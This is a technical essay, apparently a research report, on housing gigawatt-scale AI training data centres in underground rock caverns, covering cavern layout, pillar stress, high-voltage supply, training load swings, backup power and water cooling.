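| Baihetan, China | hydropower | 34 × 89 × 438 m | 14,900 m² |
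| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | physics | 69 m in diameter | 3,700 m² |

Six halls the size of Gjøvik would hold a gigawatt's racks on a single level, but there is little reason to build halls that wide. Racks stand in rows that can end at a column or a wall, so they don't need the uninterrupted floor that an ice rink does. Support also gets more expensive quickly as the span grows.

Height is more useful to a data centre than width. SUNeVision's newest building in Hong Kong has 5.7 m from one floor slab to the next. At that spacing, and leaving room for the arch, the Dinorwig hall could hold eight storeys with a total of about 34,000 m², enough for the racks of the gigawatt load. A hall the size of Baihetan's could hold 14 storeys and about 200,000 m². A flat vertical wall cannot act as an arch and tends to be less stable the higher it goes, but hydropower engineers have dealt with that problem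 many times.

Limestone mines offer the most floor area. In room-and-pillar mining, miners cut a grid of rooms and leave pillars of rock to hold up the roof. The Civil Engineering and Development Department's *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary* reports that such mining around Kansas City has produced more than 2.3 million m² of developed space, which companies use for warehouses, factories and offices. SubTropolis is the best known of these mines. Springfield Underground, elsewhere in Missouri, has 240,000 m² of leasable floor and already has a data centre as a tenant. If the other tenants moved out, Springfield would have room for about 240 MW at the Hong Kong ratio and 800 MW in the optimistic case.

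The mines can be so open because they are shallow. For regularly spaced pillars, a simple estimate assumes that each one carries the weight of the rock directly above it plus its share of the rock above the rooms:

average pillar stress = original vertical stress ÷ (1 − fraction of rock removed)

If miners remove 75% of the rock in a level, the remaining pillars carry four times the original stress. At 67 m, the depth of the Boyers mine, the pillar stress is about 7 MPa, which sound limestone should bear comfortably. At 600 m it would be about 64 MPa, and the miners would have to leave far more rock in place.

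An old mine offers free space but has disadvantages. Its pillars are wherever the miners left them, and the rooms may be too low for a second floor. The roof may also have been safe enough for miners working there temporarily but not for billions of dollars of accelerators. NGI's safety factors show how much the standards can differ. Engineers treat a 12 m mine room as if it were 3 m wide at a ratio of 4, but as the full 12 m at a ratio of 1.0. A developer would probably need to add bolts and sprayed concrete before moving racks in.

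### Eight caverns, worked through

Suppose a builder excavates eight parallel caverns, each 20 m wide and 200 m long, with 25 m of rock between neighbours. Each cavern has 4,000 m² of floor on one level, for a total of 32,000 m². The 7,700 racks of the gigawatt load would just fit, leaving about 1,000 m² for everything else. The complex would be 335 m across and cover 6.7 hectares, slightly less than half of which would be cavern floor.

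The 25 m pillars are fairly wide. According to the Geotechnical Engineering Office, a pillar's width is typically between half and all of the cavern's span or height, whichever is greater. With 20 m removed out of every 45 m, the pillars carry about 1.8 times the original vertical stress, or 4.8 MPa at a depth of 100 m. The office recommends that a pillar be at least 1.5 times as strong as the stress on it, so these would need a strength of a little over 7 MPa. Good granite should be that strong, even though jointed rock is much weaker than an intact sample. Such a pillar is more likely to fail by sliding along a joint that slopes through it, which engineers have to check from the geology of the actual site.

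Builders have used rock pillars thinner than the usual range. Chin and colleagues (2023) describe a pair of caverns in Hong Kong, each about 26 m wide and 30 m high, with only about 11 m of rock between them, in difficult ground with little rock cover. At the other extreme, the oil caverns at Mongstad in Norway are 18 m wide and have 50 m pillars. Thinner pillars would let the builder fit the complex into a smaller area, but they would not reduce the amount of rock to remove.

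A single level would leave most of a cavern's potential floor space unused. Four storeys of 5.7 m, plus an arch rising 4 m, need a height of about 27 m, and 25 m pillars are still within the usual range at that height. Singapore has built caverns with this cross-section. The first phase of the Jurong Rock Caverns, which opened in 2014, has five oil-storage caverns 20 m wide and 27 m high, all longer than the 200 m assumed here. They are in sandstone and siltstone under the seabed, about 130 m down, according to Eco-Business' *Government study on option of building below ground*. Jurong is a precedent for the excavation but not for fitting it out, because oil needs neither floors nor dry air.

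With four storeys, each cavern would provide 16,000 m² of floor space, and all eight would provide 128,000 m². That is enough for 128 MW at the Hong Kong ratio, or about 430 MW in the optimistic case. Eight caverns could therefore house the 100 MW load, but they could house 300 MW only if the designers used space well. They could not house a gigawatt in either case.

| IT power | Caverns needed, optimistic | Caverns needed, Hong Kong ratio | Volume of the caverns |
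|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 | 7 | 0.2–0.7 million m³ |
| 300 MW | 6 | 19 | 0.6–2.0 million m³ |
| 1 GW | 19 | 63 | 2.0–6.5 million m³ |

These volumes exclude access tunnels and shafts, which can add a great deal. The caverns for a gigawatt would be 1.3 to 4.4 times the size of Jurong's first phase, which stores 1.47 million m³ of oil. Helsinki has built an unusual amount underground, and its more than 400 underground premises total about 9.5 million m³. The upper estimate for a gigawatt is about two thirds of that. The project would be very large, but the individual caverns would be routine.

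Finding suitable rock may be harder than supporting it. In a single row with 25 m pillars, 19 caverns would occupy 17 hectares and 63 would occupy 57 hectares. A fault or a band of crushed rock could easily cross an area that size. Weak zones range from a few centimetres to several hundred metres wide, and designers try to avoid them or cross them by the shortest route. A gigawatt site would probably consist of several groups of caverns in the better rock, connected by tunnels. Longer tunnels would require longer cables between the groups of accelerators.

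Stacking one row of caverns above another would save area, but the rock between them has to be thick. As a general guide, the Geotechnical Engineering Office recommends a thickness of at least the largest span or height of the adjacent caverns, which is 27 m here, and it requires detailed analysis for anything under 20 m. At a Norwegian mine, 8 m has been enough between caverns 13 m wide. Building several concrete floors in one tall cavern uses the height much better than leaving 27 m of rock between two shorter ones.

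Those floors have to carry racks that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each. A rack that covers 0.72 m² exerts a pressure of about 19 kilopascals (kPa), or 27 kPa if its footprint is closer to the half square metre that Epoch AI gives. Strong granite can withstand several thousand times as much, but a concrete slab could be overloaded. SUNeVision's new building has a design floor loading of 20 kPa, which leaves almost no margin under a 19 kPa rack and would be too little for 27 kPa applied everywhere. Racks cover only part of the floor, though, and the average load is only 3.4 kPa if each rack's weight is spread over 4 m², including the aisles. Engineers would therefore concentrate on the strips beneath the rows and the route along which workers wheel the racks in, and would then add the weight of pipes, coolant and cables.

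Since 1978, Norway's National Archives in Oslo has kept its records in a four-storey building inside a rock cavern 15 m high, with a screen under the roof to catch drips. Full shelves of paper are heavy, as computer cabinets are, but they don't need 130 kW per cabinet.

### The Hong Kong and Singapore studies

Two governments with very little land have looked seriously at putting data centres in rock, and Singapore's study went further towards a layout. The government commissioned the study in 2009, and it proposed an "underground science city" of 40 linked caverns beneath Kent Ridge Park, with laboratories and data centres for up to 4,200 workers (Feng, 2012, *JTC looking at plan for underground science city*). Surbana Jurong, the firm that drew up the concept design, gives the area as 20 hectares on its page *Underground Science City*. The study found the scheme feasible, in the same sedimentary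 rock formation that holds the oil storage caverns at Jurong.

Forty caverns in 20 hectares leaves 5,000 m² for each, including its share of the pillars and tunnels. If the proportion of open floor were the same as in the eight-cavern layout, one level would provide about 89,000 m² in total. At the Hong Kong ratio, that is slightly less than a 100 MW load would need, even if the data centre filled the whole complex. Extra storeys could multiply the floor area. The researchers meant to work there would also have needed a good deal of the space.

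JTC, the state industrial developer behind the science city, returned to the idea in July 2017 through an agreement with the operator Keppel (Tan, 2017, *Keppel Data Centres signs partnerships for sustainable data centre innovation in Singapore*). They planned to produce a concept and design specifications for an underground data centre that could match the performance of one above ground, according to The Energyst. Singapore's more recent planning has turned to other uses for caverns. The Urban Redevelopment Authority's *An Underground of Possibilities* mentions the ammunition store at Mandai and the oil caverns at Jurong, which are already built, and another cavern that planners are exploring for construction aggregate.

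In a feasibility study for the Hong Kong government, the engineering firm Arup recommended adding data centres to the official list of uses for caverns. Arup judged about two thirds of the territory suitable for cavern development and selected five areas of more than 20 hectares each, as The Register (2013) reported. Twenty hectares has room for about 22 of the four-storey caverns worked out above, or 350,000 m² of floor, before any allowance for access tunnels. In theory, a single area could support about 350 MW at Hong Kong's own ratio, and a gigawatt in the optimistic case.

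Arup's study was about land supply and included no design on that scale. The Geotechnical Engineering Office's later guide has half a page on data centres, a checklist of needs such as uninterruptible power, good internet connections, flood protection and control of temperature and humidity. In 2023 the government was still exploring the idea and had held a forum for the industry, according to the Development Bureau's *Cavern development and challenges*. A government engineer, Tsang Wai-hon, warned there that rock pillars partition any cavern complex, so it may not suit large facilities that cannot be subdivided. Racks are easy to divide among halls, but a training run is harder to split because the racks constantly exchange data.

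Hong Kong has studied cavern development for decades, but the Legislative Council's *Planning and development of underground space in selected places* (2020) counted only four completed projects. Arup found that underground facilities generally cost more to run, and that caverns become more attractive once the value of the land they free is counted. The 240 MW Sandy Ridge project, which the government awarded in March 2026, is on a surface site, and the developer expects it to open within 42 months. Hong Kong has suitable rock, a severe land shortage and more experience of planning caverns than most places, so its choice is fair evidence that a surface site is easier when one is available, but not that 240 MW would have been too big for the rock.

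## Can a gigawatt of electricity be brought into a cavern?

Yes, engineers have been doing it since the 1980s. Pumped-storage power stations, many of which have their machinery inside a mountain, use cheap electricity to pump water up to a high reservoir, then release it through turbines when demand is high. With all six pumps running, Dinorwig in north Wales draws about 1,650 MW from the grid, more than the 1,200 to 1,400 MW that the gigawatt reference load needs, including cooling. A training run is harder to supply than a set of pumps, though, because its demand can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

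### Why high voltage has to reach the cavern

For a given amount of power, a lower voltage means a higher current and thicker conductors. In the three-phase supply that grids use,

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

as long as voltage and current rise and fall in step. One gigawatt is about 1,440 A at 400 kV, a transmission voltage, but about 17,500 A at 33 kV, a common voltage for local distribution. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose nearly 150 times as much at 33 kV, if it didn't melt first. The table gives the current for each reference load with its cooling included.

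| IT power | Total power | Current at 400 kV | Current at 132 kV | Current at 33 kV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 120–140 MW | 170–200 A | 530–610 A | 2,100–2,400 A |
| 300 MW | 360–420 MW | 520–610 A | 1,600–1,800 A | 6,300–7,300 A |
| 1 GW | 1,200–1,400 MW | 1,700–2,000 A | 5,200–6,100 A | 21,000–24,500 A |

If each 33 kV circuit carried 700 A, a gigawatt site would need 30 to 35 of them. At 400 kV, a single circuit could carry the whole load, and a second would provide backup if the first failed. The 100 MW load is small enough for a 132 kV supply, which Lefdal already brings into its mountain.

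High-voltage circuits need little space. The cable tunnel under the Severn and Wye estuaries in Britain is 3.1 m in diameter and holds two 400 kV circuits with a capacity of 2,600 MVA each. (A megavolt-ampere (MVA) equals a megawatt when voltage and current are in step.) At the Hua'an pumped-storage project in south-east China, 500 kV cables run about 1,020 m through a tunnel from the underground transformers to a switchyard on the surface, according to its environmental report, *福建华安抽水蓄能电站 500kV 开关站工程环境影响报告书*. The alternative to cable is a gas-insulated line, a metal pipe with the conductor held in pressurised gas at its centre. Designers chose one for the Shanshan station in Xinjiang, where two circuits will run to the surface through a shaft and a tunnel with a combined length of nearly 1,360 m.

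### Dinorwig and Fengning

Dinorwig's grid connection is a good template for a gigawatt cavern. National Grid's *Key milestone as first new Dinorwig electricity cables powered up* describes cables that run 12 km from a surface substation at Pentir to a 400 kV substation inside the mountain. The company is replacing the original 1970s cables with three new circuits and had switched on two of them by 2026. ENGIE's *Dinorwig Power Station* lists the underground switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits, as rated for 4,000 A at 420 kV. A gigawatt site would need about half that current.

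Six transformers of 340 MVA each then step the voltage down to 18 kV for the pump motors. Five could supply up to 1,700 MW, so the set could run a gigawatt data centre with one transformer out of service. They stand in their own hall, 160 m long, 23 m wide and 17 m high, beside the larger machine hall. The transformer hall's floor area of about 3,700 m² is just over 1% of the 300,000 m² that the gigawatt load needs even in the optimistic case, so putting the main transformers underground adds very little to the excavation.

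Fengning, north of Beijing, is larger still, with 12 units of 300 MW, or 3.6 GW in all, in a powerhouse 414 m long. Four 500 kV lines connect it to the grid, according to ESS News' *World’s largest pumped storage power plant fully operational in China* (2025). Fengning can generate 3.6 GW, and reversible units draw a similar amount when they pump. At Dinorwig, for instance, each unit generates 288 MW and draws 275 MW on average. *多机型超大型抽水蓄能电站电气主接线和厂房布置研究* (倪, 吴 and 王, 2026), a study of Fengning's electrical layout, describes a transformer cavern with several looped lanes, so that fire crews and maintenance vehicles can reach the equipment.

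Pumped storage is good evidence that the power can be brought into a cavern, but it provides very little evidence about cooling. Fengning is expected to use 8.71 TWh a year for pumping and return 6.61 TWh, an efficiency of about 76%. If the losses are equal in each direction, about 13% of the electricity is lost during pumping, and the water carries much of that away. The rest of the energy leaves the cavern stored in the water pumped uphill. A data centre doesn't store energy this way, so it has to get rid of almost a gigawatt of heat for each gigawatt it draws.

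### From the transformer hall to the rack

33 kV suits a single cavern, although it is too low for the whole site. In the optimistic layout of 19 caverns, each would need 63 to 74 MW including its share of the cooling, or about 1,100 to 1,300 A at 33 kV. Two or three circuits could carry that current from the transformer hall, and smaller transformers near the racks would reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts.

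That end has many more pieces of equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre at Meta with about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Power enters each hall through three main switchboards of about 3 MW each, then passes through smaller switchboards to panels of up to 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. Meta budgets 2.7 MW of each main switchboard for computing. At that rate, the three reference loads would need about 37, 111 and 370 main switchboards, plus all the panels and cables downstream of them.

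Inside the rack, power has conventionally been delivered at 48 V, at which a 132 kW rack needs 2,750 A. A 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 A, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). That is more than the entire gigawatt would need at 33 kV. The industry is therefore moving to 800 V direct current, which Nvidia says needs 45% less copper than the usual 415 V alternating current. Direct current also removes some conversion steps, but its faults are harder to interrupt.

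A newer device, the solid-state transformer, could convert medium voltage straight to 800 V using electronics and a much smaller transformer core. The space saved would matter more in a cavern than on the surface. Song and colleagues list reliability, insulation and fault protection among the problems engineers still have to work on. A builder starting now would therefore be safer planning for ordinary transformers.

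### The heaviest load through the tunnel

A conventional transformer of 340 MVA typically weighs a few hundred tonnes, compared with 1.4 tonnes for a rack. It is likely to be the heaviest single item on the site, and the builder has to size the access tunnel for it. The tunnel's slope and bends matter as much as its width, since the transformer travels on a long, slow trailer. Dinorwig's builders made tunnels wide enough for two lorries to pass. If the route is too tight, a designer can replace one three-phase transformer with three single-phase units, which are each lighter but together take up more floor space.

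High-voltage cable is heavy too. One of the new circuits at Dinorwig weighs about 1,500 tonnes and consists of three cables, each with 14 sections. Each section is about 870 m long and, if that weight is for the whole circuit, weighs about 36 tonnes. The tunnel also has to stay clear after construction so that a replacement can be brought in if a transformer fails. Delivery times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Song and colleagues, so a spare kept underground would be well worth the floor space.

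### Heat from conversion

Every step between the grid and the chips loses some power as heat. Losses of 5% of IT power would be 5 MW, 15 MW and 50 MW for the three reference loads. The last is more than Lefdal's entire operating capacity.

Losing only 5% of the electricity in power delivery would be a good result. Large transformers lose less than 1%, but Meta allows 4% of a rack's power for losses in the rack's power supplies, before counting the switchboards and smaller transformers upstream. Ordinary commercial data centres do far worse. Song and colleagues use a breakdown in which 22% of a site's electricity goes to neither computing nor cooling, with power-supply losses given as the example. The lost power becomes heat that is awkward to remove, because the liquid loop cools the chips while switchboards and many power supplies release their heat into the room air.

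### Load swings

In a conventional training run, all the accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results almost in unison, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 accelerators might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, an 80% drop that takes milliseconds. These swings recur every few seconds, and less regular ones occur when the run saves its progress, restarts or hits a fault.

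An 80% drop at the gigawatt load would be 800 MW. The real swing should be somewhat smaller, because pumps and storage servers keep running and, as Meta found, even synchronised racks peak a few milliseconds apart. It would still far exceed what grids allow. Song and colleagues report that the Danish operator lets large loads change by 60 MW a minute and Alberta's by 10 MW. At the Danish rate, an 800 MW change would have to be spread over more than 13 minutes.

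Even smaller swings can do harm if they are regular. The generators on a grid oscillate slightly against one another at natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can amplify that motion (*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, 2026). Grid monitoring has already linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025).

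None of this depends on whether the racks are underground, and surface operators have found several remedies. The cheapest is to keep the chips busy. Meta runs a small program that does meaningless arithmetic during the pauses, drawing up to about 800 W per accelerator, and yields when the real work needs the chip. It removed the power swings across a large training cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists a similar program among the company's methods, along with on-site energy storage and power limits that the chips enforce themselves.

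Jensen and colleagues object that such programs waste energy and leave the grid unprotected if the software fails. They propose a battery and an electrical filter at each rack, which work without software control. Their prototype handles 10 kW, less than a tenth of a modern rack. Nvidia's GB300 racks already contain capacitors, but these cover only dips of up to about 60 milliseconds. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) suggests starting jobs a few seconds apart so that their power swings partly cancel, which helps a site with many jobs but not one filled by a single run.

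The storage needed depends on the event it has to cover. A two-second dip of 800 MW involves only about 0.4 MWh. If the run crashed and the load had to fall by 800 MW at 60 MW a minute, a battery would have to absorb nearly 90 MWh, or more than 500 MWh at Alberta's limit. Running dummy arithmetic on the chips could lower the load gradually without a battery, unless a cooling failure caused the crash, because the chips would then have to stop at once.

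The case for using software rather than batteries is even stronger underground. Dummy work adds heat, but the cooling plant has to be big enough for full load anyway. Batteries in the caverns would take up excavated space and add a fire risk. The operator could put them on the surface beside the grid connection, but the power swings would still pass through the underground cables and transformers.

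### Does a training site need backup power?

Most data centres have batteries, called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), that take over the instant the grid fails, and diesel generators that start soon afterwards. A bank or hospital needs its computers to stay on, but a training run can stop and resume from its latest checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model and its progress.

Microsoft has already built its Fairwater data centre near Atlanta on this principle, with no UPS, on-site generation or duplicate power feeds for its accelerators. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site at about 321 MW of IT power, slightly above the middle reference load. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid supply and says it can achieve 99.99% availability.

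Full backup power is poor value for the accelerators. Over a 100-day run, 99.99% availability means about 14 minutes without power, and 99.9% means 2.4 hours. Each outage also wastes the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. If ten outages each wasted an extra hour, the total at 99.9% availability would be a little over 12 hours, about half a per cent of the run. Hardware faults stopped Meta's Llama 3 run far more often than that.

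One complication is that a UPS also carries a site through brief dips in grid voltage, which could otherwise stop the run. Some grid operators require large loads to stay connected through such dips, because a sudden mass disconnection is itself dangerous. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line caused 1.5 GW of data centres in Northern Virginia to disconnect from the grid together, and operators had to take emergency measures, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other complication is deliberate attack. Checkpoints would save the work, but if the line outside were attacked and took a month to repair, the run would still be a month late.

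Some equipment needs power even when the accelerators are off. People need lighting, ventilation and alarms to get out of a cavern safely. Drainage pumps must run in any site below the water table or, like Lefdal, below sea level. The control system, the network and the checkpoint servers also need power. So do some of the coolant pumps, though there is little new heat to remove once the racks are off. The controls should cut power to the racks before the coolant stops, since a 132 kW rack would overheat very quickly without coolant.

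This essential load is small. Dinorwig generates up to 1,728 MW and needs 12 MW to run the station. If a gigawatt data centre needed about the same in an emergency, four 3 MW diesel generators would be enough, plus a spare or two. Backing up the entire site would take 400 to 470 of them, all needing fresh air and an outlet for their exhaust. Leaving the accelerators without backup therefore saves more underground than on the surface.

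### Grid supply or a private power station

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Song and colleagues put construction at 18 to 36 months and the grid operator's work at 5 to 10 years. The total wait ranges from about two years in Mumbai and two and a half in Dallas to seven in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam or Tokyo. Grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands have paused new applications.

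A cavern's developer could spend part of that wait on construction. If excavation and fitting out take more than three years, as the bunker owner Larry Hall estimates, a developer near Dallas could have the connection before the halls were ready, while halls in Virginia might stand empty for years. But a cavern also needs good rock, which limits the developer's choice of regions with spare power.

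A training site could get a grid connection sooner if it agreed to pause when demand peaks. Grid operators usually plan for those few hours a year, and one analysis cited by Song and colleagues found that the US grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut back very slightly during them. Training suits this arrangement because it can be interrupted. Song and colleagues report that electricity is worth less than a tenth as much to an interruptible job, such as training, as to a service that customers are waiting on.

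A developer can also get more computing out of a limited connection by running more chips at lower power. In Meta's simulations, lowering each GB200's limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W cut its power by 17% but its performance by only 5%. With more chips on the same supply, the whole cluster did 9% more work. The extra racks need more floor space, but each megawatt saved is also a megawatt of heat that the cavern's cooling system doesn't have to remove.

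Some grid operators push developers to generate their own power. Since December 2025, Ireland's operator has required new data centres of 10 MVA or more to have generation on site or nearby. Developers usually choose gas turbines, which could stand on the surface and feed the cavern by cable. There they would be as exposed as a substation, and easier to find because they give off hot exhaust. Underground, they would need an enormous supply of air. An underground nuclear reactor would need no air for combustion, but it would add its waste heat to the site's.

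A private supply also makes the load swings more dangerous, because there is no large grid to absorb them. Jensen and colleagues say that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute. Ten of them would take 4 to 8 minutes to follow an 800 MW swing, which happens in a fraction of a second. The operator of such a site would have to smooth the load, and would want storage that works even if the software fails.

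Hydropower is the only large power source that engineers routinely put in caverns. Its turbines need no air and release little heat for their output. A data centre next to an underground station on a large river could draw its power through a short tunnel, with no overland lines, and would have flowing water nearby. Few places have a gigawatt of year-round river power that no one is already using. Pumped storage consumes more electricity than it returns, so it can't make up for a lack of river power, but it could cover a long interruption. Fengning's upper reservoir stores nearly 40 GWh, enough to run the gigawatt load and its cooling for a little over a day.

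## How would the heat get out?

Water would have to carry the heat to the surface. Over a 90-day run, the rock around the caverns could absorb at most two or three per cent of the heat from a gigawatt of computers. Getting rid of the rest would take a large river, the sea, cooling towers or several hectares of outdoor fans. Hydropower engineers routinely build pipes and tunnels big enough for the flow, so choosing where to release the heat is harder. The outlets that work almost anywhere are large, exposed and easy to see.

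Current heats the circuits it flows through, so all the power the computers draw becomes heat, except for a trace that leaves as light through optical fibres. A site with 1 GW of IT power therefore gives off 1 GW of heat around the clock, plus the losses from its power supplies, pumps and fans.

One formula gives the water needed to remove it:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

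Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,190 joules. If the water warms by 10 °C on its way through the site, removing 1 GW of heat takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10), or about 24,000 kg of water a second. That is 24 m³/s, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. At 3 m/s, a reasonable speed for a large pipe, the site needs one pipe 3.2 m across to bring the water in and another to take it out.

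| IT power | Flow at a 10 °C rise | Pipe diameter, each way | Flow at a 20 °C rise | Pipe diameter, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2.4 m³/s | 1.0 m | 1.2 m³/s | 0.7 m |
| 300 MW | 7.2 m³/s | 1.7 m | 3.6 m³/s | 1.2 m |
| 1 GW | 24 m³/s | 3.2 m | 12 m³/s | 2.3 m |

Losses of 5% in power delivery would add 5% to each flow. A designer would probably use several smaller pipes, so that repairing one does not stop the whole site. Four pipes 1.6 m across carry as much as one of 3.2 m.

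We can check the formula against an early Soviet reactor. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reports that from 1954, engineers at reactor A at Mayak in the Urals raised the flow of cooling water to 7,000 m³ an hour and its outlet temperature to 95 °C. If the water entered at 20 °C, the formula gives 610 MW. Diakov puts the reactor's average power over the following years at about 600 MW.

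The pipes and the flow would both be normal for an underground site. At full output, the turbines at Dinorwig pass nearly 400 m³/s of water, about 16 times what the gigawatt load needs if the water warms by 10 °C.

### Why the rock can't absorb it

The surrounding rock would not keep a data centre cool by itself. Rock conducts heat slowly, so a heated wall soon warms the rock just behind it, and that warm layer slows the heat that follows. Caves stay cool all summer because almost nothing heats them.

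For a large flat wall that stays at a fixed temperature above the surrounding rock, the standard result is:

heat flow per square metre = conductivity × temperature difference ÷ √(π × diffusivity × time)

Conductivity, typically 3 watts per metre per degree for hard rock, measures how readily heat passes through the rock. Diffusivity, typically 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ m² per second, measures how fast a temperature change spreads through it. If the wall is kept 20 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, each square metre absorbs about 100 W after one day, 11 W after 90 days and 5 W after a year.

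At the 90-day rate, absorbing 1 GW would require about 94 km² of wall, more than one and a half times the area of Manhattan. The 19 caverns of the optimistic gigawatt layout have about 0.35 km² of walls, floors and roofs, so on day 90 they would absorb about 4 MW. The 63 caverns of the larger layout would absorb about 12 MW. The averages over the 90 days are twice as high, because the rock absorbs heat faster at the start. Letting the walls get 40 °C warmer than the rock would double the heat absorbed, but the halls would be too hot to work in.

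Smaller loads don't help, because the number of caverns shrinks along with the heat. The 100 MW load would need 9.4 km² of wall, but its two to seven caverns would have only 0.04 to 0.13 km².

Pipes drilled into the rock would carry heat to more of it. A 90-day run at 1 GW produces about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ joules. A cubic metre of rock with the properties above stores about 46 million joules when it warms by 20 °C, so the run would need about 0.17 km³ of rock, a cube roughly 550 m on each side. Heat spreads only a few metres through rock in 90 days, so the pipes would have to be close together to heat the cube evenly. At a spacing of 5 m, they would need about 6,700 km of boreholes. Unless someone pumped the heat out again, the rock would take centuries to cool before it could be used for another run.

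Groundwater can remove more heat than bare rock because it moves and carries the heat away, as the mine lake at Boyers does for a much smaller load.

Stored water is more useful as a short-term buffer. One of the standard caverns, 20 m wide, 27 m high and 200 m long, would hold about 100,000 m³. Warming that much water by 20 °C would absorb the heat from the gigawatt load for about 2.4 hours, or from the 100 MW load for about a day. This could keep the run going during a short failure of the outdoor cooling.

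### Depth, pumping and pressure

Depth adds little pumping power if the water circulates in a closed loop. The weight of the water going down balances the weight of the water coming up, so the pumps only have to overcome friction. In the 3.2 m pipes, that would take about 1 MW for each kilometre between the caverns and the surface, counting both directions. Heat exchangers, valves and smaller pipes would add resistance. If they added 0.2 MPa, pumps that are 80% efficient would need another 6 MW.

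An open system can use much more power. Suppose the caverns are 100 m above a river and the operator pumps water up to them, then lets it spill back down. Lifting 24 m³/s by 100 m takes about 29 MW, or nearly 3% of the site's IT power. Sealed pipes that stay full on the way back would recover most of that. Warming the water by 20 °C instead of 10 °C would halve the flow and therefore the power needed to lift it. A site below the level of its water, like Lefdal, avoids the lift.

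Pressure is a bigger problem than pumping power. Every 100 m of depth adds about 1 MPa, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. At 300 m, a steel pipe 3.2 m across would need a wall about 31 mm thick, assuming a working stress of 150 MPa, and would weigh about 2.4 tonnes per metre. Such pipes can be built, since hydropower plants use similar steel linings in their pressure shafts. However, the cooling loops in racks usually run at only a few tenths of a megapascal.

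A designer would therefore put heat exchangers in or near the caverns. Two streams of water flow past each other in an exchanger, on opposite sides of thin metal plates, so heat crosses but pressure does not. The exchangers also keep river mud and salt out of the racks. Each one needs a temperature difference of a few degrees between the streams, because heat flows only from the warmer side to the cooler one, and a deep site might have two in series between the chips and the outside.

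A large pipe can also flood the site. If the full 24 m³/s escaped into a cavern with a floor of 4,000 m², the water would rise by a metre in less than three minutes. A closed loop limits the danger because it holds a fixed amount of water. If the water came from a river or the sea and the caverns were below the level of that source, it could keep flowing in, so the pipe would need valves that shut automatically. The heat exchangers would also be safer in a separate cavern with its own drainage.

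### Warmer coolant needs fewer chillers

Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. If the racks need water at 20 °C and the air outside is at 35 °C, a chiller has to cool the water. A chiller works like a refrigerator and needs a lot of electricity. If the racks can take water at 45 °C, as Nvidia says Vera Rubin can, the 35 °C air can cool the water directly.

*Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers Through Grade-Matched Cooling and Corridor Screening* (He, Qu and Zuo, 2026) assumes that electric chillers use about 15 MW to provide 53 MW of cooling. At that ratio, chillers would need about 285 MW to cool the whole gigawatt load. That electricity also becomes heat, so the site would have to release nearly 1.3 GW outdoors.

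A warm-water system still needs some chillers, because about 13% of a GB200 rack's heat goes into the air. People and equipment need that air to be much cooler than 45 °C, so the coils that cool it need cool water. For the gigawatt load, the chillers would have to remove about 129 MW of heat and, at the same ratio, would use 37 MW of electricity. With fully liquid-cooled racks, they would only have to remove the heat from the power equipment.

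He and colleagues propose saving the electricity another way, by replacing electric chillers with absorption chillers, which run on heat, and piping in that heat from plants that burn municipal waste. They calculate a net grid saving of 117 to 264 MW for a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity running at 70%, but supplying all the cooling would take 3 to 148 typical waste plants. By their figures, an absorption chiller also needs about 1.3 units of heat for each unit it removes from the site, so about 2.3 units would have to be released outdoors instead of one. Using warmer coolant achieves most of the saving with much less equipment.

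Builders of underground sites have an extra reason to avoid large chillers, which would take up excavated floor in the caverns or need protection on the surface. If they cool with warm water instead, the pipes will give off heat. With water entering the racks at 45 °C and leaving at 55 °C, they would have to insulate kilometres of pipe to keep it from heating the halls and tunnels.

### Rivers, lakes and the sea

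The simplest way to release the heat is to draw cold water from a river or the sea, warm it in a heat exchanger and return it, as Lefdal does with its fjord. Power stations do this on a much larger scale.

*Invasion strategy and abiotic activity triggers for non-native gobiids*, a study of invasive fish on the Rhine, gives cooling-water figures for the nuclear power station at Philippsburg in Germany. Between 2011 and 2014, the station drew an average of 41 m³/s of water and at times up to 96 m³/s. Its permit allowed it to return the water 8 to 10 °C warmer than the river. At the average flow, the water could carry away 1.4 to 1.7 GW of heat within that limit, more than the gigawatt load would release at a PUE of 1.2.

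Seawater works much the same way, and a coastal site never runs short of it. *How Much Is Too Little to Detect Impacts?*, a study of a Brazilian nuclear station's effects on marine life, reports that the station takes in 120 m³/s for an output of about 1,966 MW. That is five times the flow for the gigawatt load. Near the outfall the water averaged 32 °C, compared with 27 °C in most of the bay, and the warm layer was about 2 m deep. The operator adds chlorine at the heat exchangers, a common way to stop shellfish and algae from growing in them. A cavern by the sea would need something similar, as well as metals that resist salt.

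The need to protect fish usually limits river cooling more than the chips' temperature requirements do. Even a river at 25 °C is cold enough when the coolant is at 45 °C. An operator could in theory draw less than 10 m³/s of river water and warm it by 25 °C, but would then discharge it at 50 °C. Epoch AI notes that hot discharges can harm aquatic wildlife and that the Clean Water Act regulates them in the United States.

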